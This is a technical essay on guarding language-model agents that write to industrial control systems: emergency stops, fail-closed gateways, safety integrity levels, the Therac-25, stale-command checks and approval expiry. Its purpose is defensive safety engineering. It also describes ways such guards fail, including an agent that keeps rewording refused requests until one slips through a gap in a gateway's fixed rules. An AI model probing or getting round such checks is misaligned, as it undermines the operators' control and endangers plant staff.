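During a ramp, the reactor temperature lags the setpoint by an amount that approaches Rθ, the ramp rate times the reactor's time constant, which is 10 °C here. A ramp from 40 to 80 °C takes 40 minutes, and at the end the reactor is at 70.2 °C, 9.8 °C behind the setpoint. If the emergency-stop signal arrives then and only the gateway responds, it blocks further writes, but the setpoint in the PLC stays at 80 °C. The reactor warms to 76.4 °C after ten minutes and 78.7 °C after twenty. Although the gateway has followed its policy, the reactor gains nearly 10 °C during the emergency as it approaches 80 °C.

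The cumulative limit of 10 °C per hour would prevent such a long ramp, but it hardly reduces how far the reactor temperature still has to rise. Under this limit, an agent can move the setpoint from 50 to 60 °C in two steps a minute apart. Just after the second step, the reactor has warmed by only 0.5 °C and has 9.5 °C left to rise.

A real emergency stop acts on the equipment. According to NIST's *A Guide to the EU Machinery Directive*, European law has required a machine's emergency stop to halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional hazards, and to start protective movements where necessary. The law has also required that the stop order remain in force until someone deliberately releases it, and that the release not restart the machine.

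A plant that has such a function still benefits from the gateway's rule, which keeps an agent from changing the setpoint while people deal with the emergency. But according to otgate's documentation, the gateway never replaces hardware interlocks or a safety system. The documentation also doesn't describe a latch, so an agent that keeps retrying could presumably get a write accepted as soon as the shutdown signal clears, although the reactor policy would still require a person's approval.

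### Why cutting the power is not always safe

The condition that a stop must not create new hazards rules out a single method for all machines. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises for the company's robot arms:

- **Category 0** removes power immediately.
- **Category 1** brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes power.
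- **Category 2** brings it to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

According to Schneider Electric, the manufacturer's risk assessment and the machine's function determine which stop categories the machine needs. Categories 0 and 1 are suitable for stopping in case of danger, according to wenglor's *Stop Category*, but category 2 is not, since the drives keep their power.

A category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, can take longer to stop a machine than a category 1 stop, which can use the motor to brake first. Suppose a centrifuge is spinning at 3,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) and friction slows it by 10 rpm every second. Without power, it takes five minutes to stop. If its motor can brake it by 100 rpm every second, a category 1 stop takes 30 seconds.

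The categories describe moving machinery and fit a reactor only loosely, but reactors have the same problem. Cutting all power turns off the heater, the stirrer and the cooling pump together. If the reaction releases heat, the contents may keep warming, and without stirring some parts can become much hotter than the thermometer shows. A better sequence turns off the heater at once and keeps the stirrer and cooling running until the vessel is cool. The European Commission's guide to the Machinery Directive likewise treats removing power as only one way to control a hazardous function, along with stopping the function or preventing its hazardous action.

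At ICARUS, the pumps that circulate liquid nitrogen have backup power because they keep the argon cold and its pressure down. The argon pumps and heaters have no backup power, so they stop in a power cut.

### When the guard signal cannot be read

An interlock has to read its guard signal over a connection that can fail. If otgate can't read the shutdown tag, it fails closed and refuses the write. If it instead assumed that there was no emergency, any network failure would remove the protection, and a serious accident can easily damage the network.

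The rule applies only when the gateway cannot read a signal. The reactor policy blocks writes when the shutdown tag is true. If a broken wire makes the PLC's input drop to zero, the tag reads false, and the gateway treats this as permission to write. Engineers therefore commonly reverse the signal, so that the circuit carries a voltage only while everything is normal. A broken wire or lost power supply then produces the same signal as an emergency. A frozen value still looks normal, so it is just as useful here to check that the source is still updating, as described earlier for the setpoint.

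Failing closed also blocks helpful commands. During a network fault, an operator who works through the gateway couldn't lower the setpoint either, which is another reason to keep a panel that doesn't depend on the gateway.

A refusal leaves the plant running on its last accepted setpoint. The same happens if the gateway crashes. The gateway's documentation calls this the safe direction, because the agent loses access while the PLC keeps control. It is safe if the reactor can hold that setpoint unattended, but it may not be if the agent had made a temporary change that it meant to reverse.

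The EU's Machinery Regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, requires some machines to do more than refuse a command. Remote-controlled mobile machinery must stop automatically if it receives a stop signal, finds a fault in a safety-related part, or detects no validation signal within a specified time. An autonomous mobile machine must carry out its safety functions by itself, even while a remote supervisor gives it orders. The right response to a missing signal depends on the equipment, since a vehicle can usually stop where it is, but a reactor may need to keep cooling.

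### Agents above a set of interlocks

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tests language-model agents on a simulated chemical plant that turns isopropanol into acetone in a heated reactor and separates the products in a distillation column. The agents can change setpoints and the feed rate, start standby pumps, and request auxiliary operations such as emergency cooling. Eleven latched interlocks have priority over the agents, which cannot change the thresholds or bypass the overrides. Six of the interlocks stop the plant and end the run. The table shows four examples.

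| Measured quantity | Trips at | Reset possible | Main action | Stops the plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor temperature | 348 K (about 75 °C) | Below 345 K | Heating off, emergency cooling on | No |
| Reactor pressure, first stage | 4.00 bar | Below 3.80 bar | Heating off, gas vents fully open | No |
| Reactor pressure, second stage | 4.35 bar | Below 4.13 bar | As above, and feed limited to 40% | Yes |
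| Column pressure | 1.35 bar | Below 1.28 bar | Feed, heating, reactor outlet and steam off, cooling water fully open | Yes |

The first pressure stage keeps the feed running because this reaction absorbs heat, so fresh material helps cool the vessel. Keeping the feed running could be dangerous in a reaction that releases heat. Vyas and Mercangöz chose the thresholds and actions for the benchmark and did not derive them from a formal hazard study.

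Once the reset condition held, the agents could request a reset of the interlocks that don't stop the plant. A reset in these runs is therefore not evidence that a person would have judged it safe to continue.

Twenty scenarios introduced faults such as failed pumps, leaks and a wrong pressure reading. Without agents, 18 of them ended in a plant stop. The next table gives the number of stops with agents, for different ways of checking their proposals before execution. In the first row, the agent could act every five minutes while a fault lasted. In the other rows, it acted mainly when a new problem appeared.

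| Model | No further check | Second call to the model as judge | 30-minute simulation | Fixed rules | Fixed rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Agents prevented many stops, often by starting a standby pump. With event-driven decisions, three of the models each had seven stops without checks, and adding checks changed that number little. The checks made more difference when GPT-5 nano made repeated decisions and for Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest of the open models. The fixed rules, which test an action's evidence, authority and procedure, reduced Llama's stops from 13 to 7. But the rules also required the model to fill in a structured record, which may have helped it find an action.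 Without the rules, Llama took no action in the four scenarios with a single failed pump.

These figures measure lost production more than danger. A plant stop usually means an interlock worked, although the count also includes runs that ended in damage or a numerical failure. All runs had the same interlocks, so the study can't show how much harm they prevented. In the four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, an offline analysis found no single permitted action that kept the plant within its limits, so a controlled shutdown may have been the best possible result.

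An agent could also make an interlock trip sooner. When the drum that collects condensed product was leaking, an unchecked agent lowered the drum's level setpoint, which drew out more liquid. The low-level interlock stopped the plant after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 minutes without an agent.

Each combination ran only once per scenario, with small models far from the strongest of 2026. The simulation also paused while an agent decided. With the simulation check, Mistral 7B took an average of 405 seconds per decision, or nearly seven minutes. Without intervention, the plant tripped 6.9 minutes after one pump failed. On a real plant, the interlock would probably have acted before the agent did.

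An interlock's command can also fail. In one of the faults, the valve that releases hydrogen could open to only 20%, whatever the interlock commanded.

The simulated interlocks read the true state of the process, which interlocks in a real plant cannot do. One fault made the control system's pressure reading 1.2 bar too low, which affected the control loop but not the interlocks. A real interlock depends on a sensor, and if it had shared the faulty one, the first pressure trip would have come at a true pressure of 5.2 bar instead of 4.0 bar.

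## How far an interlock can be relied on

A trip at 85 °C protects the reactor only if a sensor measures the temperature, logic compares it with the threshold, and a final device such as a cooling valve operates.

Suppose the sensor has a 0.4% chance of failing when the reactor overheats, the logic 0.1% and the valve 0.5% (made-up figures). The trip then fails on about 1% of demands, the occasions when it has to act. Flawless logic would only reduce the failure rate to 0.9%, so perfecting the software does little good if the valve is unreliable.

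### How the parts fail

A thermometer stuck at 72 °C never triggers the trip. A slow drift is harder to notice and can do almost as much harm. In the earlier example of filter and valve delays, the reactor became dangerous at 95 °C and could heat up by another 6.7 °C before the cooling valve fully opened. If the thermometer reads 6 °C low, the trip comes at a true temperature of 91 °C, and the valve may not be fully open until 97.7 °C.

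The process itself often causes such faults. IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003), the main international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, lists corrosion, frozen material in pipes, suspended solids and polymerisation for designers to consider. A crust of polymer on the reactor's thermometer would slow its response, which matters most when the temperature is rising fastest.

The threshold can be wrong because an engineer chose or typed the wrong number, but it can also become wrong when someone changes the sensor's range. Many sensors send their reading as a percentage of a range. Suppose a trip is set at 85 °C, and somebody remotely changes the sensor's range from 0 to 100 °C to 0 to 150 °C without changing the trip logic. At 85 °C the sensor now sends 57%, which the logic converts to 57 °C, so the trip doesn't act until 127.5 °C. IEC 61511 therefore requires write protection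 on such sensors unless a safety review allows remote changes.

Technicians sometimes bypass a trip to test it while the plant runs. A trip that otherwise fails in 1% of demands fails in about 2% if forgotten bypasses disable it for four days a year. IEC requires a key lock or password on bypass switches and an alarm or procedure that alerts the operator to a bypass. But *The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017), a retrospective on a series of radiation accidents, describes recent safety-critical systems that let operators turn off alarms without any indication that the alarms were off.

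A final device can also carry out its command and still fail to protect the plant. Suppose a reaction releases 60 kW of heat and the cooling normally removes up to 100 kW. If a partly blocked pipe reduces the cooling to 50 kW, the reactor keeps warming even with its cooling valve fully open. The valve's position looks correct on the operator's screen, but a flow measurement would reveal the fault. The position of the hydrogen valve in OperAItor might also look correct if the screen showed only the command.

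Many of these failures stay hidden because a trip may not have to act for years. If hidden failures occur λ times a year and staff test the trip every T years, the average probability of failure on demand is roughly

λT/2

because a failure stays hidden for half the interval on average. With 0.02 hidden failures a year and an annual test, this gives 1%. Testing every two years doubles it.

### Safety integrity levels

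Process-safety standards sort safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that are needed only occasionally, the level depends on the average probability of failure on demand.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which the function reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
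| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole function, from sensor to valve. A function with a controller suitable for SIL 3 doesn't reach SIL 3 if its valve sticks once in 50 demands.

Ordinary control systems can be relied on much less. Under the 2003 edition of IEC 61511, engineers can claim only a risk reduction factor below 10 for a control system that isn't designed to the standard. They also can't assume that such a system has fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 11 years. Ed Marszal, who works on the standard's US committee, says in a 2025 podcast by his consultancy Kenexis that the later edition allows a factor of up to 10.

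The credit is low partly because the control system may have caused the emergency. Marszal uses the example of a fired heater, in which liquid flows through tubes inside a furnace. If the flow drops, the tubes can overheat and burst. The control system could reduce the flame to a minimum when it detects low flow, but if a faulty flow sensor caused the problem, a safeguard that uses the same sensor won't detect the low flow.

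The standard also limits how many parts of one accident scenario can involve the ordinary control system. The plant can claim one safeguard in that system if a control failure starts the scenario, and two if something else does, such as a failed pump. A backup controller doesn't change these limits, since it shares components with the main one and takes over only if something detects the main one's failure.

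The gateway is ordinary software too, so a factor of 10 is about the most a plant could reasonably claim for it. Kenexis stresses that even this claim requires documentation, regular tests, protection against tampering and change control. otgate's simulator tests would hardly be enough. It is also unclear whether an agent's bad command would count as a control failure under the rule about shared control systems. If it does, a plant with a gateway and a rate limiter in its PLC could claim credit for only one of them.

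### What two safeguards achieve together

Suppose an agent issues 0.5 hazardous commands a year, or one every two years. The gateway lets one in ten through, and a separate trip fails once in 100 demands. If the two fail independently, the expected number of accidents is

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0005 per year

or one in 2,000 years.

Now suppose the gateway also has an interlock that refuses to raise the setpoint when the reactor is already too hot, and that it reads the same thermometer as the trip. If there is a 5% chance that this thermometer has failed at a low reading, and both safeguards depend on it, the sensor alone contributes

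0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 per year

or one accident in 40 years, fifty times the first result. The trip's supposed failure rate of once in 100 demands must also have left out the sensor, because a trip that depends on a sensor with a 5% chance of having failed can't do better than once in 20.

A separate thermometer for the trip helps even if it is no more reliable than the shared one. The trip then fails in about 6% of demands. If the gateway is still credited with a tenfold risk reduction, the accident rate is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.003 a year, about an eighth of the rate with the shared sensor.

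Separate sensors can still fail for the same reason. Kenexis gives the example of two flow transmitters that connect to the pipe separately but both plug up because they are in the same liquid. If one in ten thermometer failures disabled both thermometers, these shared failures would contribute 0.0025 accidents a year, almost as many as all the independent failures.

The least certain number in this calculation is the 0.5 hazardous commands a year, which Joo and Kim's trial does not estimate. If the true rate were 5 a year, every result would be ten times higher, but the shared-sensor design would still be fifty times worse than the first design. The calculation is therefore more useful for comparing designs than for predicting accidents.

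The factor of 10 also depends on an unstated assumption about how a gateway fails. A deterministic check lets through every command that fits a gap in its rules, such as the first write after a restart, rather than a random tenth of dangerous commands. An agent that varies its requests after each refusal may eventually find the gap. If it tried ten variants, each with an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance of at least one passing would be 65%.

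If five hazardous commands a year reached the trip and staff tested it annually, a hidden failure would probably go unnoticed until one of those commands arrived. For functions in continuous use, IEC bases the SIL on dangerous failures per hour. The example trip's 0.02 dangerous failures a year is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which corresponds to SIL 1. Plant owners shouldn't let an agent routinely rely on the trip to correct its mistakes.

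### Keeping the safety system separate

Independence requires the trip to have its own sensor and logic, and sharing a final device with normal control also weakens it. If the cooling valve sticks shut during normal control, the reactor warms up until the trip commands the same stuck valve to open. IEC allows such sharing only if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. A separate contactor to cut the heater's power and a second cooling valve would avoid it. The standard also normally requires a manual control, such as an emergency stop button, that can operate the final devices without the safety system's logic.

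The safety system can send its readings to an agent, but the agent should have no write access to its thresholds, resets, bypasses or program. Indirect access is easy to overlook. In a batch plant, the control system may send the safety system the name of the running recipe, which determines the trip point. If one recipe has a trip point of 85 °C and another 110 °C, an agent that can select the recipe can raise the trip point by 25 °C while the vessel still holds the first recipe's product.

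According to the standard, a control system becomes safety-related if operators use it to select options or bypasses and a fault in it could stop the safety system from working. By the same reasoning, an agent that makes these selections would become part of the safety function, and it would be very hard to show that a language model is reliable enough for this. For SIL 2, the 2003 edition requires an assessment of certain programmable controllers to confirm that they don't use artificial intelligence.

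The engineering workstation needs particular care because it can change the safety program and activate bypasses. The IEC suggests that a plant may have to disconnect programming panels during normal operation. This would also stop an agent that gained control of the workstation from making those changes.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, also has guidance for weaker safeguards, those that reduce risk by a factor of ten or less. *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions* calls for independence from ordinary control wherever reasonably practicable, periodic tests for hidden dangerous faults, and control over access to the software. These are reasonable minimum requirements for a gateway whose owner counts it as a safeguard.

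*On the Design of a Slow Control Interlock System* (2026) argues that separating interlock logic from monitoring equipment limits the time-matched data available for diagnosing faults. It proposes combining both functions on one chip for uses such as MRI scanners, where an unnecessary shutdown is expensive and can itself be dangerous. A plant could get much of the same benefit by copying the safety system's data to the monitoring equipment over a one-way link, which would give the agent no path back to the safety system.

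### Why some protection has to be faster

EAST, an experimental fusion device in China, heats a gas until it becomes plasma and confines it with magnets. Its main plasma control system runs a cycle every 100 microseconds. The PLCs in its original interlock system took about 4 milliseconds to respond, or about 40 control cycles. *The Upgrade of EAST Safety and Interlock System* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) describes a new design with three tiers.

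| Tier | Response time | Typical inputs | Typical task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardwired circuit | Under 1 microsecond | Plasma current | Turn off radio-wave heating if the current falls too low |
| Fast electronics | Within 50 microseconds | Plasma current, electron density, power-supply faults | Stop heating and fuelling, and reduce most magnet currents to zero |
| PLC | Slower than 1 millisecond | Status of cooling water, vacuum and other systems | Handle interlocks for slow equipment |

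The middle tier uses a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with configurable internal circuits. It can calculate with several measurements and still respond within half a control cycle. The hardwired circuit is faster but only compares a signal with a threshold set by an adjustable resistor. The PLC is the slowest but can easily handle many signals from different parts of the site.

The tiers mostly deal with different hazards, so a slower one is not necessarily a backup for a faster one. If the fast electronics fail to stop the heating, a PLC that responds four milliseconds later may be too late. Zhang and colleagues report response times but no failure rates, so the design is better evidence of speed than of reliability.

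The example reactor can heat up by at most 20 °C per minute, or 0.03 °C during a 100-millisecond scan, so a PLC is fast enough. A hardwired thermal cut-out is still worthwhile because it keeps working if the PLC's program is wrong.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that treated tumours with electrons or X-rays, lacked such a backup. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traces the accidents to several causes, including the manufacturer's decision to rely on software for protection.

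The earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. The manufacturer, AECL, chose not to duplicate all of them in the Therac-25 because the computer could monitor the machine. AECL also reused some of the Therac-20's software. One of the errors behind two Therac-25 overdoses in Tyler, Texas, was also present in the Therac-20, but the older machine's hardware interlocks prevented it from causing injuries.

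A different error caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, on 17 January 1987. The machine had a turntable that moved equipment into the path of the beam. Before treatment, the operator could turn it to a position with a mirror and a light for aligning the patient. The software was supposed to block the beam while the turntable was in that position, but the check could fail in the following way:

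1. While the machine waited for its setup to finish, one routine ran several hundred times. Each time, it added 1 to a variable called Class3.
2. A second routine checked the position of the equipment only if Class3 was not zero.
3. Class3 occupied one byte, which can hold numbers from 0 to 255. On every 256th pass it rolled over to zero, and the second routine skipped its check.
4. The operator pressed the "set" button just as Class3 was zero. The software found no fault and turned on the full beam, although the turntable was still in the alignment position.

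If the button press was timed randomly, it had about a 1 in 256 chance of hitting that pass. A tester could easily have pressed the button dozens of times without finding the fault. AECL corrected the fault by setting Class3 to a fixed nonzero number on each pass instead of adding 1.

In the Therac-25 accidents, the radiation dose sensors couldn't catch the error either, because the concentrated beam overwhelmed them and they indicated a low dose. As Leveson and Turner point out, engineers need to design for the worst case, so an interlock's sensor has to work in the conditions it is meant to detect.

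AECL's 1983 safety analysis was falsely reassuring. It left out programming errors and assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to the computer selecting the wrong energy. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a later study used a general software failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, or nearly one failure per year of continuous operation. But that study applied the same rate to every kind of software failure, which is also hard to justify.

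Leveson concludes from cases like this that probabilities can't account for specific software flaws and shouldn't be the basis of safety decisions. She cites the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that people can verify and had lost no certified submarine in 54 years. IEC 61511 still uses numerical targets but says that engineers can judge many design errors only qualitatively. The same criticism applies to the earlier calculation, which can show that a shared sensor is a bad idea but can't include a bug that nobody has found.

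After the Yakima accident, the US Food and Drug Administration concluded that software alone could not ensure the machine's safety. The modifications included a hardware circuit that stopped the beam after one dangerous pulse and a separate sensor for the turntable's position. Further interlocks, independent of the computer, backed up the software's control of the beam's energy and movement.

The accidents are strong evidence against relying on a single piece of software to prevent a catastrophe, but weaker evidence against software interlocks in general. AECL had one programmer write the code, with very little documentation and apparently little separate software testing, long before IEC 61511 existed. Leveson and Turner note that engineers can also build protection against software errors into the software itself.

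Coding errors were also an unusual cause of software-related accidents, according to Leveson. In most, the program met its requirements, but the requirements were wrong. A hardwired interlock doesn't help if its designer made the same mistake. The reactor policy's interlock has this kind of weakness because it can't stop a ramp already under way, even if its code has no bugs.

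## Changes between the check and the effect

An interlock can work perfectly and still let a harmful command through if the plant changes after the check. D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of an assembly station whose conveyor has stopped while the station waits. A planner built on a language model takes about a second to decide to restart the conveyor, and the command may then wait for an operator's confirmation. Meanwhile, somebody pauses the line to clear a jam. The restart command was appropriate when the planner chose it and is still correctly formed, but it could now start the conveyor while a person is working on it.

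### From decision to effect

D'Agati and colleagues built XAIR, a program that checks such commands, and divide the life of a command into five moments:

1. **Decision:** the planner chooses an action.
2. **Validation:** XAIR tests the command for the first time.
3. **Last check:** XAIR tests it again, just before sending it.
4. **Release:** the command leaves for the controller.
5. **Effect:** the controller carries it out.

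Each command carries the time it was decided, a maximum age, and the conditions it depends on, in this case that the line is running and the robot's gripper is open. Checking the age alone isn't enough, because a pause can make a command obsolete within milliseconds. In one test, a guard that checked only the age released every obsolete restart command.

XAIR can test only the conditions that somebody has written down. When the planner's command left out the line state, XAIR released the restart after every pause. It stopped doing so once an operator's rule added the line-state condition to all restart commands.

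The last check can also miss an earlier change if it reads a copy of the plant's state. The PLC holds the original line state, and XAIR reads a copy from a database. Suppose a change takes 5 milliseconds to reach the database, and a command takes 15 milliseconds from the last check to its effect. The check misses a pause that occurs in the 5 milliseconds before it, because the copy is out of date, or in the 15 milliseconds after it. The restart therefore goes ahead if the pause occurs at any point in those 20 milliseconds. A faster network shortens this period but cannot reduce it to zero.

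Checking the line state inside the PLC's own scan removes the gap. If the same scan reads the state and starts the conveyor, and nothing else can change the state during that scan, the line cannot be paused between the check and the start. The PLC rejects the command if the line was already paused, and a later pause stops the conveyor in the normal way.

This works only for state that the PLC owns. The restart may also depend on which product the station should build. If a production-scheduling system sets that, the PLC has only a copy of the product choice, and the original can still change between the check and the restart.

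### How many obsolete commands got through

The main test used an emulated controller with a 10-millisecond scan. D'Agati and colleagues submitted restart commands, paused the line up to 200 milliseconds later, and counted the restarts that took effect on a paused line.

| Last check | Containers on one server | Local Wi-Fi network | Wide-area link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck against the database | 567 of 1,100 | 44 of 180 | 42 of 180 |
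| Atomic commit in the database | 569 of 1,100 | 51 of 180 | 37 of 180 |
| Conditions, in the controller's scan | 0 of 2,200 | 0 of 360 | 0 of 360 |
| Version number, in the controller's scan | 0 of 2,200 | 0 of 360 | 0 of 360 |

An atomic commit tests the command and records the permission in one indivisible database operation. This gives an exact record of what XAIR permitted and when. However, the command still has to travel to the controller afterwards, so nearly the same number of commands got through.

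The rate of about one half depends on when the testers chose to pause the line, so the delays at which pauses often failed are more useful. At least half of the pauses failed to stop the restart when they came 6 to 16 milliseconds after submission on the single server, 20 to 40 milliseconds on the Wi-Fi network, and from 160 milliseconds up to the longest delay tested on the wide-area link.

D'Agati and colleagues acknowledge that the zeros follow from the design, so these results mainly confirm that the programs worked as intended. Valid commands still got through. A repeat with OpenPLC, a software PLC, gave a similar pattern. About one in six restarts took effect on a paused line without a check in the scan, and none of 180 did with either kind of check. No test moved a real conveyor. The "effect" in OpenPLC was a register change, and the researchers say a trial with a physical PLC is still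 missing.

### A pause that someone has undone

Suppose the operator pauses the line, clears the jam and resumes before the restart command arrives. The line is running again, so the command passes a check of the conditions, even though the planner made its decision before the interruption. This may be harmless, but plant staff may want a new decision after anyone has worked on the line.

The PLC can detect the interruption with a version number, a counter that goes up by one whenever the line state changes. Suppose the counter stood at 17 when XAIR read the state. XAIR then sends a restart command that applies only if the counter is still at 17. The pause raises the counter to 18 and the resumption to 19, so the PLC rejects the command.

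In 2,000 tests with a pause and a resumption, 582 restarts were executed after the interruption with the interlock in the controller's scan, and none with the version check. When the interruption ended before XAIR's last check, XAIR released all 250 commands without versions and none with them. A general-purpose policy engine gave the same results, so the protection comes from the version number rather than anything specific to XAIR.

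A version number must not repeat while an old command could still carry it. The counter in the OpenPLC test resets to zero after a restart and rolls over after about 327 seconds. This caused no problems in tests with much shorter deadlines, but a command that waited five and a half minutes for approval could match the counter by coincidence. A larger counter, together with a number that increases at every restart, would prevent this.

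The checking software should also take the expected version from its own record instead of asking the model for it. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* with small language models that proposed operations such as restarting jobs and deleting files. When the check used the version that the model wrote, unsafe operations got through in about 5% of decisions. The rate was 14.7% for Phi-4-mini, which often wrote a different version from the one it had been shown. For example, if a model reads 17 but writes 18, and a dangerous change then raises the counter to 18, the check passes. When the check used the software's own record, no unsafe operation got through. These tests used a simulator and a database, not plant equipment.

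### The cost of refusing after every change

A version check also refuses valid commands when something harmless has changed. Let λ be the average number of updates per second that advance the version, and Δ the time in seconds between reading the version and comparing it. If updates arrive at random, the chance that none arrives in that time is e^(−λΔ), so the chance of wrongly refusing a valid command is

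1 − e^(−λΔ)

At 0.5 updates a second and a delay of 0.1 seconds, the chance of refusal is about 4.9%. If the command waits one minute for a person's approval, the expected number of updates at the same rate is 30, and the check will almost certainly refuse the command. If the version number changes only after relevant updates, and these occur once an hour on average, a five-minute wait leads to refusal in only 8% of cases.

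D'Agati and colleagues measured how often valid commands failed on a controller with three fast-changing variables besides the line state. When one version number covered all the variables, 37% of valid restarts failed at 60 changes a second, 92% at 150 and all of them at 300. The formula predicted 40, 73 and 88%, so it underestimated the failures at the two higher rates, probably because XAIR's copy lagged further behind. With a version number for the line state alone, the controller refused none of 800 valid commands at any rate.

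Zheng and colleagues avoided the problem by testing the conditions directly. Their test blocked no operations after harmless changes, while a version check on the same records blocked 80% of such operations. But a direct test misses a pause that has been undone, and theirs also missed all five additional hazards that its written conditions did not cover.

A better compromise is to raise the version only when a condition becomes true or false. Suppose a command requires the reactor to be below 70 °C. Sensor noise constantly changes the temperature reading, so raising the version with every new reading would cause nearly every command to be refused. Raising it only when the reading crosses 70 °C would filter out the noise but still register a brief rise above the limit. In a replay of pressure data from a hydraulic test rig, where the pressure never crossed its threshold, counting every change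 caused 37% of valid commands to be refused, while counting only crossings caused no refusals.

The database then has to retest the conditions whenever a value they use changes. With 10,000 conditions, XAIR's database could apply only about 5 to 11 updates a second, but a single reactor would need only a few conditions.

### Commands that wait for approval

A delay of minutes is much riskier than one of a few milliseconds, which matters only if the plant happens to change at that moment. D'Agati and colleagues used a job shop's production log to estimate how often a machine that was idle at the time of a decision was no longer idle when the command arrived.

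| Time of the decision | After 1 minute | After 5 minutes | After 30 minutes | After 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At a random moment in the idle period | 0.13% | 0.58% | 3.0% | 5.4% |
| As soon as the machine becomes idle | 14% | 21% | 35% | 43% |

An agent that reacts to events often acts as soon as something changes, which is the less favourable case. The figures come from one job shop, and other plants may differ widely.

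otgate deals with part of this risk. According to Glama, the gateway holds a write that needs approval as a pending request, checks the policy again when a person approves it, and blocks the write if an interlock has become active in the meantime. Requests that nobody answers expire after a set time.

The documentation doesn't describe a version check, so a shutdown that starts and ends while a request is pending could probably go undetected. Suppose an agent requests 55 °C at 12:00, the emergency shutdown is active from 12:02 to 12:06, and an operator approves the request at 12:08. The new check finds no active shutdown and allows the write, although the request dates from before the emergency. A simple remedy is to cancel all pending requests whenever the shutdown becomes active.

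An approval's expiry time should depend on how quickly the plant can change. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) calculates it by dividing the distance to a limit by the recent rate of change. If an approval assumes that the reactor stays below 70 °C, and the temperature has recently changed by 0.5 °C per minute, the approval lasts eight minutes at 66 °C and two minutes at 69 °C.

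In five simulations of computer networks and software systems, 3.4 to 24.7% of approvals that were right when given were wrong eight steps later. The expiry rule reduced this to between 0 and 1.8%. In the one simulation that compared performance, the rule did not reduce it on average, whereas a fixed age limit clearly did. A step has no common length in seconds across the simulations, so the percentages can't be applied to a plant. The rule can also fail if the process suddenly speeds up, as it can in an exothermic reactor.

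Das proposes that the last component able to refuse a queued write should check the operating mode and interlocks again, even if another component checked them when the write was queued. Each write's permission would work only once and, in the draft's example, expires after five seconds. The draft is one individual's proposal and has no test results, and Das notes a related patent application. The proposal allows a gateway to be the last component in some systems, but D'Agati and colleagues' results suggest that a gap would then remain between the gateway and the PLC.

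### Why stop commands skip these checks

Refusing an uncertain command is sensible for a restart but dangerous for a stop. An operator who wants to halt the conveyor shouldn't have to wait because the database is down or the line's version has changed. XAIR accepts any correctly formatted stop, regardless of its age or conditions. The operator's policy defines which actions count as stops, so a planner cannot get a restart through by labelling it a stop. Emergency stops don't pass through XAIR.

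The exemption creates a new problem if an older restart is still on its way. The stop overtakes the restart and halts the conveyor, and the restart then sets it moving again. XAIR prevents this by recording the time of each stop and rejecting older commands for the same equipment. D'Agati and colleagues tested this rule by delaying a restart's last check and sending a stop up to 60 milliseconds after the restart. XAIR released the restart after the stop in 483 of 660 trials without the rule, and in none with it. The rule cannot block a restart that has already left XAIR.

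The reactor's "cool now" command, described earlier, should likewise bypass the rate limit, the version check and the approval step, and it should cancel older requests to raise the setpoint. An ordinary write should not get this exemption just because it lowers the setpoint, since rapid cooling can also do harm.

### Success messages and silent failures

Even after a command has passed every check, the reply may not show whether anything happened. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) let a language-model agent write and run recipes on a sputtering machine, which coats mirrors with layers about a nanometre thick. They found several ways the agent's tools could give misleading information about the machine.

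| Reply to the agent | Possible state of the machine |
|---|---|
| Success | The control software has only accepted the command. If an interlock then refuses it, the refusal appears only in the event log |
| Success, for a command in an unsuitable format | The software has discarded the command without a log entry, and the power supply is still off |
| None, because the connection broke | The command may or may not have taken effect |
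| Success, for an abort | The shutdown has only begun and takes about 30 seconds. An open dialog box can hold it up until a person closes it |
| A power-supply reading | The reading is old, and the supply is delivering 0 volts |

The old reading mattered in the first run on the real machine. The recipe needed a glowing plasma to deposit anything, but none formed, and the agent couldn't tell from its readings. A person at the machine noticed and ordered an abort.

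The study covers one machine, and Penkov owns the company that sells its control software. This calls for caution about favourable claims, but less about the reported faults, because the study attributes seven of the 16 defects it lists to that software, its configuration or a local recipe.

OPC UA has a similar problem. According to the OPC Foundation, a server sometimes writes to an intermediate system and cannot tell whether the device received the value. It should then return the success code Good_CompletesAsynchronously. A gateway that treats every code beginning with "Good" as confirmation could record a setpoint that the PLC never received. If one call changes several tags, some writes can succeed while others fail, and the server doesn't undo the successful ones. An agent that tries to raise the temperature and the feed rate together might change only the feed rate.

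### Reading the value back

The remedy is a read-back after every write. For the reactor, the gateway could work as follows:

1. Write the setpoint, then read it from the PLC and confirm that the reading is newer than the write.
2. If the value matches, apart from rounding, store it as the last accepted write and report success.
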